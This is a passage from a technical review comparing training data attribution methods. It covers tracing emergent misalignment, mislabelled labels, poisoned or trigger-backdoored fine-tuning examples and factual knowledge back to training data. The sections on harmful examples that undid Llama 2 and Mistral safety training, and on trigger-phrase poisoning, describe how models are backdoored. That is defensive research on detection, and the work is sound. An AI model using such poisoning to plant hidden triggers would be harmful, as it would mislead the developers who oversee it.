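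Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions across the datasets and traits. The two scores that need little compute were competitive when the training data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. They did much worse when the connection between the two was remote. Vector Filter, for example, sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples when tracing the effect of maths mistakes on the evil trait. But in the Llama tests, influence functions did worse than the vector-based methods, so we can't assume that a gradient method that needs more compute is always more reliable.

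These results are a reason for caution about choosing a method by its LDS. Vector Filter sometimes chose better deletions than EK-FAC, even though it is not designed to predict the results of retraining and EK-FAC is. But the methods also used different queries. EK-FAC scored examples for their effect on particular answers, while the vector methods scored them for a trait, which is closer to what the judge measured. Part of the advantage may come from this closer match. Paulo and colleagues get some of the same benefit with ordinary gradients by weighting answers according to the judge's scores.

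Both groups judged their methods by filtering and retraining rather than by LDS. Measuring LDS as well would be practical for models like these. Paulo and colleagues retrained 12 times for each deletion they tested, so training once on each of 100 random halves of the data would take about as many runs as eight of those tests. If f were the judge's average score, the result would show directly whether the method that best predicts the behaviour on random halves also chooses the best deletions.

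Kowal and colleagues also tried deleting examples in groups, starting with the most influential group. They grouped examples that activated the same feature in a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into a large number of separate features. This might help with documents that say the same thing in different words, because nobody has to identify the groups by hand. On the dataset of biased opinions, deleting groups ranked by Concept Influence changed the evil trait more than deleting groups ranked by influence functions, especially when between 25% and 80% of the data was removed. Both methods ranked groups, so the comparison doesn't show whether it is better to delete groups or individual examples.

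Other researchers have tried similar methods on more realistic data. Paulo and colleagues cite *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) as evidence that filtering "production" datasets reduces misalignment after post-training. *DATE-LM* includes a task on filtering toxic and biased examples, but treats it mainly as a detection problem and warns that details of the task and data can confound the results.

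### What filtering costs in ability

Removing data can also make a model worse at things the developer wants it to do. Brittleness tests and the LDS don't measure this because they look at the effect on one output at a time. A method could therefore score well on both by finding examples that also contribute to the model's performance on many other tasks.

When Paulo and colleagues trained a model only on the least influential fifth of the data, it was less broadly misaligned, but it had also learned less of the narrow task. It gave bad advice on the original subject just under 80% of the time, compared with about 95% for a model trained on the full dataset. This side effect does no harm here because the task was giving bad advice, but it would be a drawback if the unwanted behaviour came from useful training data.

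The clearest figures come from a test by Kowal and colleagues on OASST1, a set of more than 10,000 conversation trees written by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of the messages are toxic. They fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a base model not yet trained as an assistant, on the English part. This raised its instruction-following score on a multi-turn conversation benchmark from 38 to 67, and its evil score from about 0.5 to about 2.3 out of 100. They then ranked the conversations by each method and trained only on those ranked safest.

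Vector Filter, the method that needs the least compute, gave the best result. Training on the 5% of the data that it ranked safest removed most of the unwanted behaviour, giving an evil score of 0.8, and produced an instruction-following score of 67, the same as training on all the data. Concept Influence did better than influence functions when the researchers kept more than 10% of the data. It did slightly worse when they kept very little, but that difference was within the error bars.

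Selection may not fully explain the result. The evil score generally rose with the amount of training data, so a model trained on a random 5% might also have scored below 2.3. The behaviour was rare to begin with. The benchmark covers conversation and instruction-following but not, for example, factual knowledge, which might decline more when 95% of the data is removed.

### Documents from pretraining

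All the language models above learned the bad behaviour during fine-tuning, from datasets small enough to filter and retrain on many times. But the documents that made the behaviour possible may come from pretraining. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) studies features that become stronger in four open models during misalignment fine-tuning. Strengthening or weakening individual features made the models more or less misaligned. The researchers then used attribution to look for the features' origins in a stand-in for the pretraining data, and found web documents about villains, domination and harmful agency.

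Fine-tuning on those documents did not cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model generated from the same content did. The attribution may still be correct, because a document could help build a feature during pretraining without being able to activate the behaviour later. Confirming that these documents are responsible would require controlled changes to the pretraining data, which the researchers leave to future work.

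## Finding mislabelled and poisoned training examples

People who check a dataset for wrong labels often haven't seen a particular fault to trace, so they usually rank examples by self-influence, the score an example receives when it is itself the query. A method's linear datamodeling score (LDS) gives almost no information about how well this ranking works.

### Ranking examples for inspection

Deng and colleagues trace the flipped-label test to Koh and Liang, whose 2017 paper brought influence functions to neural networks. Pruthi and colleagues later used the test to evaluate TracIn. Researchers rank the examples by self-influence, go down the list as a human checker would, and plot the share of flipped labels found against the share of examples checked.

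Checking examples in random order gives a straight line, because checking 20% of the examples finds about 20% of the errors. A perfect ranking puts all the errors first, so finding them all takes only as many checks as there are errors.

The AUC summarises the ranking in one number, but a checker can't estimate from it alone how much work to expect. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong and a method has an AUC of 0.9. If the scores of the right and wrong labels follow bell curves of equal width, the top 100 examples contain about 56 of the errors. With the same AUC but only 10 wrong labels, the top 10 examples contain two or three errors.

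*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that any example that is the only one of its kind gets a high self-influence. This usually includes mislabelled examples, but it can also include correctly labelled ones, such as a photograph of a hairless cat. The textbook also points out that the TracIn benchmark doesn't test whether any threshold separates wrong labels from right ones, so a person checking labels still has to decide when to stop. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), a review, used self-influence to retrieve mislabelled digits from the original MNIST data, where the errors had not been planted.

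Someone with a small set of trusted examples can rank training examples by harm instead. They compute each training example's effect on the total loss over the trusted set and start by checking those that raise it most. This finds harmful errors and passes over harmless ones, but it can miss a wrong label that affects only a kind of input missing from the trusted set.

### What the LDS leaves out

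An attribution method's scores form a table with a row for each query and a column for each training example. For each row, the LDS measures how well sums of the entries predict retrained models' outputs on that query. Ranking by self-influence uses every training example as a query and reads only the diagonal, which holds each example's score for itself. Park and colleagues average the LDS over test examples, so their LDS does not evaluate these self-influence scores.

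Even with training examples as queries, no LDS, however high, would guarantee that a method can find a single mislabelled example. As in the bridge example, multiplying a row by a positive number doesn't change its LDS. If a method gives every example a positive self-influence, dividing each row by its diagonal entry makes every self-influence 1 but leaves the LDS the same on every query. Ranking by self-influence is then no better than guessing. Multiplying the rows of the mislabelled examples by a large enough number would instead produce perfect detection, again with the same LDS.

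Grad-Cos is a real example. Its LDS was positive in tests by Deng and colleagues, but they point out that it can't do better than chance at finding wrong labels by self-influence. It measures the cosine of the angle between two gradients, and every gradient has a cosine of 1 with itself, so every training example gets the same self-influence score.

Ranking training examples by their harm to a trusted set uses their scores for other queries, so a high LDS on that set should be more relevant. But adding up a training example's scores across queries still requires the scores for different queries to be on the same scale, which the LDS doesn't test.

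Retraining could test self-influence directly. If an experimenter retrains 100 models, each on a random half of the data, about 50 of them will have trained on any given example. The experimenter can compare the average output on that example between those models and the rest. The standard error of the difference is about a fifth of the standard deviation between models, which is probably small enough to detect the effect of a wrong label on the output for that example. A method's self-influence scores could then be checked to see whether they rank the examples in the same order as these differences. The models would need to train on the corrupted data, not a clean version.

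### The example's own loss

An easier way to find wrong labels is to look at how badly the model does on each training example. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024), a survey and benchmark, calls the model's own prediction the most naive thing to check. A recorded label is suspicious if the model gives it a low probability, or if its margin over the strongest rival label is small or negative.

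Self-influence is closely related to this check. When example i is its own query, TRAK's formula becomes

φ(i)ᵀ (ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹ φ(i) · (1 − pᵢ)

The last factor is the model's error, and ranking examples by it gives the same order as ranking them by loss. The rest of the formula is what statisticians call leverage, which measures how unusual an example's gradient is compared with the others. TRAK's self-influence is therefore the model's error multiplied by leverage. If the model gives a mislabelled example's label a probability of 0.05 and a correctly labelled example's label a probability of 0.9, the errors are 0.95 and 0.1. The correctly labelled example then ranks higher only if its leverage is more than 9.5 times that of the mislabelled one.

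TracIn's self-influence is the squared length of the gradient. For the last layer of a two-class model, this is proportional to (1 − p)² times the squared length of the layer's input activations. If those activations have similar lengths across examples, ranking by self-influence again gives almost the same order as ranking by loss.

Weighting the error by leverage can help, because a picture of a 7 labelled "1" probably has a gradient unlike those of real 1s. This weighting can also move rare but correctly labelled examples up the list. Neither loss nor TRAK's self-influence works well once the model has memorised the wrong label, because p, the probability it gives that label, is then close to 1.

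One remedy is to use checkpoints from earlier in training, as TracIn does. Another is to use models that never trained on the example. TRAK's usual procedure includes some of these, because each of its models trains on a random subset. Averaging the error over TRAK's models therefore restores the warning sign that memorisation removed. But an investigator who has these models could average the example's loss over them without computing any gradients. That would be the right baseline for TRAK, but the benchmark by Deng and colleagues compares attribution methods only with each other and with chance.

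### Both tests on the same methods

In dattri, Deng and colleagues measured LDS and the detection of flipped labels for the same methods. They ran both tests on MNIST with two models, logistic regression and a small three-layer neural network, using 5,000 training images for the LDS. They graded the results "much better than random", "better than random" or "similar to random", which the table below shows as high, some and none. The neural network columns also reflect results from larger models.

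| Method | LDS, logistic regression | Label detection, logistic regression | LDS, neural networks | Label detection, neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | High | High | High | High |
| Influence functions (conjugate gradients or LiSSA) | High | High | Some | Some |
| Influence functions (Arnoldi) | Some | High | None | Some |
| TracIn, Grad-Dot | Some | High | Some | Some |
| Representer point selection | Some | High | None | Some |
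| Grad-Cos | Some | None | Some | None |

Conjugate gradients, LiSSA and Arnoldi approximate the inverse Hessian. Computing the inverse exactly worked for logistic regression but ran out of memory on the small network.

With logistic regression, finding flipped labels was so easy that every method except Grad-Cos got the top grade, regardless of its LDS.

The neural network results are more useful. The table compares eight methods, or 28 pairs. TRAK did best on both LDS and label detection, so its seven pairs are in the same order on both tests. Two other pairs are in opposite orders, because Grad-Cos had a better LDS than Arnoldi and representer point selection but was worse at detection. The remaining 19 pairs tie on at least one test. The LDS was therefore useful for finding the best method but little help in choosing among the rest.

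Representer point selection is the clearest example of good detection without a good LDS. It uses only the last layer, and its self-influence is the model's error multiplied by the squared length of the activations, so it can find wrong labels for much the same reason that loss can, even if its scores for other queries are useless. It took about one second on the small network, compared with 68 seconds for TRAK with 50 models, excluding the time to train those models.

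On harder data, TRAK did best on both tests. It was the only method that beat chance at finding flipped CIFAR-10 labels with a larger image classifier, and the only one with a clearly positive LDS on the larger models. But the LDS for that classifier came from a version trained only on cats and dogs, so the two results are for different models. Deng and colleagues also report each method's best result over a range of settings, but a user who doesn't know which labels are wrong can't choose settings that way.

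Some of the same researchers later ran both tests on untrained networks with random weights in *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*. For the detection test, they flipped 100 of 1,000 labels. The LDS and label detection ranked the methods in the same order. TRAK did best, and its results improved as they averaged more random networks. Influence functions and TracIn did worse than TRAK but better than chance, and representer point selection was close to chance.

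Loss should be almost useless for finding bad labels with an untrained network, because the network hasn't learned which labels are right. TRAK probably succeeds because of leverage, which can be high for a mislabelled digit even before training. Self-influence can therefore contain information that loss doesn't, and someone could use it to look for bad labels before training the network.

### Poisoned and harmful examples

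Self-influence suits random labelling errors because each error is isolated. Poisoned examples usually reinforce each other, as the 20 poisoned CIFAR-10 images probably did, so the self-influence of each can be low. Investigators therefore usually start from a faulty output and look for the training examples responsible for it, which makes simple similarity search another method to compare.

Similarity was already competitive with influence functions for text classifiers. In *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*, Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned BERT models to classify film reviews and to predict whether one sentence follows from another. For each of 50 test examples, they deleted the 500 highest-ranked training examples and retrained. On the film reviews, the probability of the original prediction fell by 0.54 with the best similarity measure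 and by 0.53 with influence functions. On sentence pairs, it fell by at most 0.31 with similarity, compared with 0.41 with influence functions and 0.45 with Grad-Dot. Scoring one test example took under 0.0001 seconds with similarity and about five minutes with influence functions over five layers.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues also tested whether the methods could find a flaw that nobody had planted. A model can wrongly learn that one sentence follows from another whenever the two share many words. For test examples where the model had made this mistake, they measured the word overlap in the top-ranked training pair.

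| Ranking | Average word overlap in the top pair |
|---|---|
| Random | 0.40 |
| Similarity of ready-made text embeddings | 0.38–0.39 |
| Influence functions | 0.43 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.55 |
| Similarity of the model's own activations (cosine) | 0.56 |

The ready-made embeddings did no better than chance, so the activations must have reflected something the model had learned from its fine-tuning data. Grad-Cos did almost as well as the activations. Pezeshkpour and colleagues found that ordinary influence rankings tended to put the same high-loss training examples at the top for many different queries. This helps with finding bad labels but hinders tracing a particular mistake. Grad-Cos removes this tendency by ignoring gradient length, which is also why it fails at finding bad labels.

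Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested larger models in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* and got more one-sided results. They used LoRA adapters to fine-tune seven-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. In one task, they mixed 20 harmful examples with different numbers of harmless ones. Even with 230 harmless examples, the fine-tuned models complied with about 90% of new harmful requests, up from almost none. In another task, poisoned examples taught the model to misbehave when a prompt contained a trigger phrase. The examples to be found were the harmful ones in the first task and those with the same trigger as the prompt in the second.

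The table gives the range for three gradient methods (Grad-Dot and two approximations of influence functions). The cut-off for recall is again the number of correct examples.

| Test | Gradient methods: top example correct | Gradient methods: recall | Representation similarity: top example correct | Representation similarity: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 20 harmful of 40 | 93–95% | 59–66% | 98% | 98% |
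| Llama 2, 20 harmful of 250 | 0.1–7% | 13–14% | 98% | 51% |
| Mistral, 20 harmful of 40 | 83–93% | 43–52% | 100% | 98% |
| Mistral, 20 harmful of 250 | 10–21% | 10–11% | 96% | 16% |
| Llama 2, one trigger | 72–73% | 73–76% | 100% | almost 100% |
| Llama 2, five triggers | 26–43% | 25–27% | 100% | 91% |

Guessing would give a recall of 50% when half of the examples are harmful and 8% when 20 of 250 are, so the gradient methods were close to guessing in both Mistral tests with harmful examples. Representation similarity nearly always ranked a harmful example first, which would be enough to show an investigator what kind of data to look for. But with Mistral it missed about 17 of the 20 harmful examples when they were rare, so deleting the top 20 would leave most of the harmful data in place.

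Similarity also performed best when Li and colleagues tested how well the methods matched each query with training examples of the same class, such as the same emotion or the same grammatical transformation. The gradient methods came close only on arithmetic problems, where they ranked the right class at the top at least 94% of the time.

They give three explanations for the poor results. First, people add a damping term λ before inverting the Hessian, to keep the calculation stable. If the Hessian H has low rank, they argue, then

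(H + λI)⁻¹ ≈ I/λ

and the method reduces to Grad-Dot. This fits the similar scores of the three gradient methods. But in a direction with curvature h, the inverse multiplies a gradient by 1/(h + λ), which is close to 1/λ only if h is much smaller than λ. How much curvature matters therefore depends on the damping.

Second, it is hard to tell when fine-tuning has converged, and the accuracy of the gradient methods changed unpredictably during training. Representation similarity stayed accurate.

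Their third explanation is that influence functions measure changes in parameters, which may not correspond to changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data and on harmless data moved the parameters by the same distance, but only the harmful data undid the safety training. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because an influence function multiplies the parameter change by the query's gradient. The score therefore reflects only movement that affects the query, not the total distance.

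Gradient length may more simply explain part of the failure. With Llama 2 and 20 harmful examples among 250, two of the gradient methods ranked a harmful example first in fewer than 1% of cases, compared with 8% for random guessing. A few harmless examples with long gradients probably came first for nearly every query, much as Pezeshkpour and colleagues had seen with BERT. Li and colleagues didn't test a method that scales gradients to unit length, so their results don't rule out gradient methods in general.

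### When contamination resembles clean data

Supporters of gradient methods can reply that planted examples make similarity search look better than it is. All the harmful examples in these tests are answers to dangerous requests, and all the poisoned examples for one trigger contain the same phrase, so a search for similar examples will find them whether or not they affected the model. Real contamination may have no common feature, or its most obvious features may also appear in useful data.

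*DATE-LM* tests the case in which harmful and useful data look alike. It hides fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 ordinary conversations, then repeats the test with safe refusals of toxic requests among the harmless data. These refusals resemble the unsafe examples in subject and style but teach the opposite behaviour. It scores each ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high only if the unsafe examples come before nearly everything else. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one less than 0.01. The attribution scores below are for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three sources of unsafe examples. WildGuard, the ready-made classifier, doesn't use that model.

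| Method | Ordinary conversations only | With safe refusals added |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.827 | 0.817 |
| Representation similarity | 0.989 | 0.585 |
| Gradient similarity (cosine) | 0.567 | 0.442 |
| LESS (cosine, with gradients adjusted by optimiser statistics) | 0.627 | 0.372 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.371 | 0.234 |

The reply is partly right. Adding refusals cut representation similarity's lead over gradient similarity from 0.42 to 0.14, but didn't eliminate it, and every gradient method also got worse. On Pythia-1B, an older and smaller model, LESS did slightly better than representation similarity in both versions of the test (0.515 against 0.498 with refusals added).

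The attribution methods ranked many refusals among the most unsafe examples, which the researchers attribute to sensitivity to style. Gradient methods should have an advantage over representation similarity, which cannot tell whether training on an example makes an unsafe answer more or less likely. Training on a refusal ought to make an unsafe answer less likely, so a method that predicts the effect of training should give the refusal a negative score. Better curvature estimates made little difference. On Llama 3.2 1B, with refusals added, EK-FAC scored 0.334 and Grad-Dot 0.302, both well below gradient similarity at 0.510.

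WildGuard hardly changed because it classifies each example by its content. It also doesn't need a faulty output to start from. But a classifier can find only the kinds of harm it has learned to recognise, and a poisoned example may look harmless when read by itself. For example, neither an obvious resemblance nor a toxicity classifier would help much in finding the wrong maths solutions that Kowal and colleagues linked to an "evil" trait.

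Neither *DATE-LM* nor the main tests by Li and colleagues measured the LDS. The nearest evidence is in *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which measured it for a small Qwen model fine-tuned on four datasets. The average LDS was 0.039 for representation similarity, which compares the model's hidden states, 0.113 for TracIn, and 0.185 for LoGra, which computes influence functions from compressed gradients. Anyone choosing a method by these averages would have rejected representation similarity, even though it beat every gradient method at finding harmful examples in the tests by Li and colleagues.

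The averages combine datasets with very different results. On FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, ready-made text embeddings had an LDS of 0.009 and LoGra had 0.198. On SafeRLHF, a set of safe and unsafe answers, both scored 0.268. Hidden-state similarity also did much better on SafeRLHF than on FLAN, scoring 0.119, just above TracIn's 0.106. When training examples differ mainly in whether they are safe, simple similarity can apparently predict retraining about as well as some gradient methods. An LDS from ordinary instruction data is therefore a poor guide to how well a method finds harmful examples, and one from data with a similar mixture of safe and unsafe text would be more relevant.

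## Tracing facts to sources: word-overlap search against gradient methods

Methods with a good linear datamodeling score (LDS) on other models have repeatedly done worse at fact tracing than BM25, a word-overlap search formula. None of the five main studies measured the LDS on the model whose facts they traced, so any link between LDS and fact-tracing performance relies on LDS results from other models.

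### What counts as a source

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) tested whether attribution methods could find the examples that taught a language model a fact. Their benchmark, FTRACE-TREX, uses labelled extracts from the T-REx collection. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Mishal Husain, works for, BBC). They made training examples by hiding the subject or object in an extract, and trained the model to fill it in. The queries are separate sentences made from templates, such as "Mishal Husain works for ___".

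A fact counts as novel if the right answer was not among the model's three best guesses before fine-tuning but was its best guess afterwards. A training sentence counts as a supporting document if its labels include that fact. Queries have 83 supporting examples on average, where versions of the same sentence with different parts hidden count as separate examples.

Scoring all 1.56 million examples with gradients would have taken too long, so the methods ranked a smaller pool for each query. The pool contained every supporting document, BM25's top 100 results, 100 examples with the same answer as the query, and 100 random examples. BM25 scores the same on this pool as on the full collection because its top results are all included. The other methods' scores are upper limits because the pool has fewer distractors than the full collection, so any method that scores below BM25 here would also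 score below it on the full collection.

The table gives the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) for novel facts. The model was mT5-base, a multilingual language model with 580 million parameters.

| Method | Using fine-tuning checkpoints | Using pretraining checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 (does not use the model) | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| TracIn | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Representation similarity | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| TracIn and similarity added together | 0.59 | 0.68 |

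BM25 outperformed the other methods even though Akyürek and colleagues tuned them and left BM25 on its default settings. Its advantage was mainly in ranking a supporting sentence first, since recall in the top ten was almost the same for BM25 (0.61) and the combined method (0.62). In the Mishal Husain example, BM25's top two results were the same sentence about a BBC programme she worked on, with different words hidden. TracIn's second result was about Tasneem Zehra Husain, a physicist.

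TracIn did better with checkpoints from pretraining, before the model had learned these facts, than with checkpoints from the fine-tuning in which it learned them. It also worked best when it used only the gradients of the embedding layer, which turns each word into a vector. In that layer, the gradient is zero for any word that an example doesn't contain, so two examples can match only through words they share, although the size of the match depends on the rest of the model. Both results suggest that methods score well on this benchmark mostly by matching similar wording, which would favour BM25.

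Akyürek and colleagues suspected two problems with their own benchmark. mT5's pretraining data included Wikipedia, so the model might have partly learned many of the "novel" facts already, and fine-tuning would then leave little for a gradient method to detect. The queries also shared many words with their sources. To remove both problems, they made a second dataset, FTRACE-SYNTH, with about 5,000 invented entities. Each entity has four names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV", and each relation has two wordings.

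On this dataset, TracIn ranked a supporting sentence first for every query, and 99.5% of its top ten were correct. BM25 had an MRR of 0.88, and 52% of its top ten were correct. TracIn's advantage here is less certain than BM25's earlier one, because TracIn again searched only a small pool. The study could not have measured the LDS, which was introduced a year later.

### Deleting what each method finds

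Park and colleagues ran FTRACE-TREX on a smaller version of the model, with 300 million parameters. The MRR was 0.77 for BM25, 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. TRAK also had a higher LDS than TracIn on the question-answering task QNLI. But Park and colleagues didn't measure the LDS on the fact-tracing model, and the agreement between the MRR and LDS rankings may depend on settings. Akyürek and colleagues got an MRR of 0.49 with their tuned TracIn, which is higher than TRAK's 0.42. Park and colleagues say the figures aren't comparable because the models differ, but model size alone probably doesn't explain the gap between TracIn's two scores. In one test by Akyürek and colleagues, TracIn's MRR fell by 0.33 just from not scaling gradients to unit length.

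To find out why TRAK lost to BM25, Park and colleagues chose 50 novel facts and deleted training examples in three ways. First, they removed the 500 examples that TRAK ranked highest for each fact, all together. Second, they did the same with BM25's top 500. Third, they removed every example with a label for one of the 50 facts. They fine-tuned models on each reduced dataset and averaged the results over eight models.

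| Examples deleted | Number | Fall in accuracy on the 50 facts |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 17,914 | 34% |
| BM25's choices | 18,146 | 10% |
| All labelled supporting examples | 10,780 | 12% |

Park and colleagues selected facts that the models answered with 0% accuracy before fine-tuning and 100% accuracy after fine-tuning on the full dataset. Models fine-tuned without any of the labelled sources still answered about 88% of the questions correctly.

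Park and colleagues offer three explanations. The labels may be wrong, the model may combine facts (as in the pyramid example), or it may learn from the form of a sentence (as with "Bulgarian" and "Korean"). They conclude that TRAK's low MRR is an artefact of the benchmark, not a flaw in TRAK.

Label errors are probably not the main reason. If many extracts stated the facts but lacked the label, BM25 should have found many of them, since they would name the same people and places. Deleting the extracts BM25 retrieved would then have done more damage than deleting the labelled examples, but it did slightly less. The other two explanations fit the results better. BM25 is unlikely to pick a sentence that places Giza in Egypt when the question mentions only a pyramid.

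Another possible explanation is that mT5 had already seen the facts in Wikipedia during pretraining, and fine-tuning only taught it to fill in blanks with the right kind of answer. The labelled extracts would then be unnecessary, and the responsible documents would be any that taught the model how to answer this type of question. TRAK may have found some of these. Deleting them should also reduce accuracy on other facts with the same relation, so measuring that accuracy would help test this explanation.

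The evidence against the benchmark is therefore good if the question is which documents are responsible. Removing all the supporting documents hardly changed the answers, so a method shouldn't be penalized for failing to rank them first. TRAK's lead over BM25 is fairly clear because their deletions were nearly equal in size, but its lead over the labels is less clear because TRAK's set was 66% larger. A random deletion would also have been a useful comparison, because the researchers chose facts that the original model got right, and some answers would probably change on retraining whatever they deleted.

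It is harder to rule out that TRAK itself is at fault. The models still got about 66% of the answers right after the 17,914 documents TRAK chose were deleted. Either many other documents could teach the same facts or TRAK missed important ones, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Searching the whole collection

Chang and colleagues then tested fact tracing on a much larger scale. They trained a model with eight billion parameters on 160 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and asked it about 5,415 facts. In the main test, each method searched all 19.6 million sentences in T-REx, which has an average of 2.5 supporting sentences per fact. They didn't train the model on T-REx itself, although C4 probably contains some of the same text. A sentence can therefore support a fact even if it wasn't in the training data.

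The table gives Chang and colleagues' results in full. "Top ten" is the share of facts with at least one supporting sentence in the top ten. The last column gives the average change in the probability of the correct answer after the extra training step.

| Method | MRR | Top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled supporting sentences | Perfect by definition | Perfect by definition | +0.52% |
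| BM25 | 0.592 | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Gecko (ready-made text embeddings) | 0.620 | 79.4% | +0.31% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | 0.1% | −0.02% |
| Gradient product, no corrections | 0.064 | 11.4% | +0.35% |
| Unit length | 0.266 | 35.8% | +0.65% |
| Unit length and curvature | 0.290 | 39.9% | +0.85% |
| Unit length and optimiser statistics | 0.300 | 41.3% | +0.71% |
| Unit length, optimiser statistics and curvature | 0.295 | 40.6% | +0.87% |
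| TrackStar | 0.365 | 49.6% | +0.90% |

BM25 and Gecko were much better than any gradient method at finding supporting sentences. But TrackStar's choices raised the probability of the right answer more than twice as much as BM25's did, and also more than the labelled sentences did. This order held with two other wordings of the questions, and separately for facts the model knew and facts it got wrong.

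A sentence was labelled as supporting a fact only if it contained a name for both the subject and the object. Chang and colleagues accept that this slightly favours methods that match words. They avoided the problem in a second test, in which the methods searched all 365 million passages of C4 and a separate language model judged whether each passage retrieved supported the fact. In a manual check of 200 of these judgements, 13% of the passages marked as supporting the fact did not support it, and 11% of those marked as not supporting it did.

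| Method | MRR | Top ten | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| Gradient product | 0.003 | 1.5% | +0.04% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.252 | 39.3% | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Both simpler gradient methods in this table use optimiser statistics. BM25 and Gecko again found supporting passages far better than the gradient methods did, so the labels in T-REx don't explain their lead.

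Chang and colleagues didn't measure the LDS. TrackStar's score comes from the GPT-2 experiment by Quirke and colleagues, where it was below EK-FAC's.

### Why TRAK failed in the larger search

Chang and colleagues' version of TRAK had an MRR of 0.401 on a pool with 300 distractors per fact, close to what Park and colleagues had found. Its MRR fell to 0.001 on the full 19.6 million sentences.

A larger pool makes the task harder for any method. If a method ranks a given share of the unrelated documents above the best supporting one, the supporting document's expected rank is 1 plus that share times the number of unrelated documents.

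| Share of unrelated documents ranked too high | Rank among 300 | Rank among 19.6 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 2.5 | 98,001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 | 1,961 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.00 | 3 |

A method with this error rate would be useless for searching the full collection, even though its rank of 2.5 in the small pool gives a respectable reciprocal rank of 0.4. Scores on the small pool also barely differ between a method that makes one error in 10,000 and one that makes one in 10 million, although only the second would be useful on a real training set. The calculation is somewhat pessimistic for FTRACE-TREX, because many of its distractors resemble the query and are harder to reject than ordinary documents.

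Large pools also contain more documents with unusually long gradients. The dot product of two gradients is the cosine of the angle between them times both lengths. Suppose a supporting document has a cosine of 0.2 with the query and a gradient of length 1, while an unrelated document has a cosine of 0.01 and a gradient of length 50. The unrelated document gets the higher score (0.5 against 0.2, leaving out the query's length). If one document in 10,000 is like this, a pool of 300 will usually contain none, but 19.6 million sentences will contain about 1,960, and they could rank near the top for many queries.

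Scaling every gradient to unit length removes this advantage. It raised the MRR from 0.064 to 0.266 on T-REx, and from 0.003 to 0.252 on C4, where the method without scaling often retrieved long, irrelevant passages. The same scaling makes Grad-Cos useless for finding mislabelled examples by self-influence, so the best setting for one task can make a method unusable for another.

TRAK has a further problem with text. It takes the gradient of the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the correct answer. For a single token (a word or part of one), this gradient is

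∇ log(p / (1 − p)) = ∇ log p / (1 − p)

A token that the model predicts with probability 0.999 therefore counts 1,000 times as much as it does in the gradient of log p, while a token with probability 0.5 counts only twice as much. When a training example has one label, TRAK's factor of (1 − p) cancels this extra weight exactly. But a sentence has many tokens, and TRAK multiplies the whole sentence by one factor based on their average probability. The easiest tokens can then dominate the score, though they are usually the least informative about the fact. Chang and colleagues found that applying the factor to each token separately raised the MRR from 0.001 to 0.122.

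This matters for anyone who chooses a method by its LDS. TRAK's reputation comes from its results on classifiers, where each example has one label and the error doesn't arise. On the larger language model, TRAK failed to find supporting sentences. Its tail-patch score was also slightly negative, so the difference between supporting and responsible documents can't explain the failure. An LDS measured on CIFAR-10 could not have revealed the problem, though one measured on a small language model might have.

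TrackStar's last improvement reduces the influence of question templates. All questions about birthplaces share a template, so their gradients have a common component, which favors documents that match the template rather than the fact. TrackStar estimates curvature partly from the questions and gives less weight to the roughly 1,000 directions (out of 65,536) that the questions share most strongly. This raised the MRR from 0.295 to 0.365.

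### What influential documents contain

Some of TrackStar's choices resemble the cases that Park and colleagues imagined. For a question about a Dutch writer's native language, the top passage says he was born in Amsterdam. For "Disneyland is named after", the top passage says Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw, which shows the pattern of the answer without mentioning Disney. When asked where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model answered "Addis Ababa", and the top passage was about a different man called Alemayehu with links to Ethiopia. The answer may have been a guess based on the name.

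For facts that C4 mentions between 100 and 1,000 times, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of a name in the fact. Across all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer. Chang and colleagues suggest that such passages make the model more likely to give that answer in general. For example, a text that often mentions New York could make the model more likely to answer "New York" to any question about cities.

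Other choices were bad. The top passage for Cadillac's home city was about a podcast, and another high-ranking passage contained a website notice that repeated the word "English" many times. A document's gradient is a sum over all its tokens, so repeated weak matches can outweigh one clear statement. We therefore can't assume that every non-supporting document in TrackStar's list is responsible for the answer.

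TrackStar retrieved more supporting documents as models grew from 154 million to eight billion parameters and as they trained for longer. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that better models rely more on documents that state the fact, but it could also mean that TrackStar's scores are more accurate for better models. Even for the largest model, the labelled sentences raised the probability of the answer much less than the documents TrackStar retrieved, so finding supporting documents and finding influential ones were still very different goals.

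Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead used EK-FAC influence functions to rank five million pretraining documents for two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions, half of which it answered wrongly. They then searched the top 500 documents for the answer, using keywords, a larger language model and manual checks.

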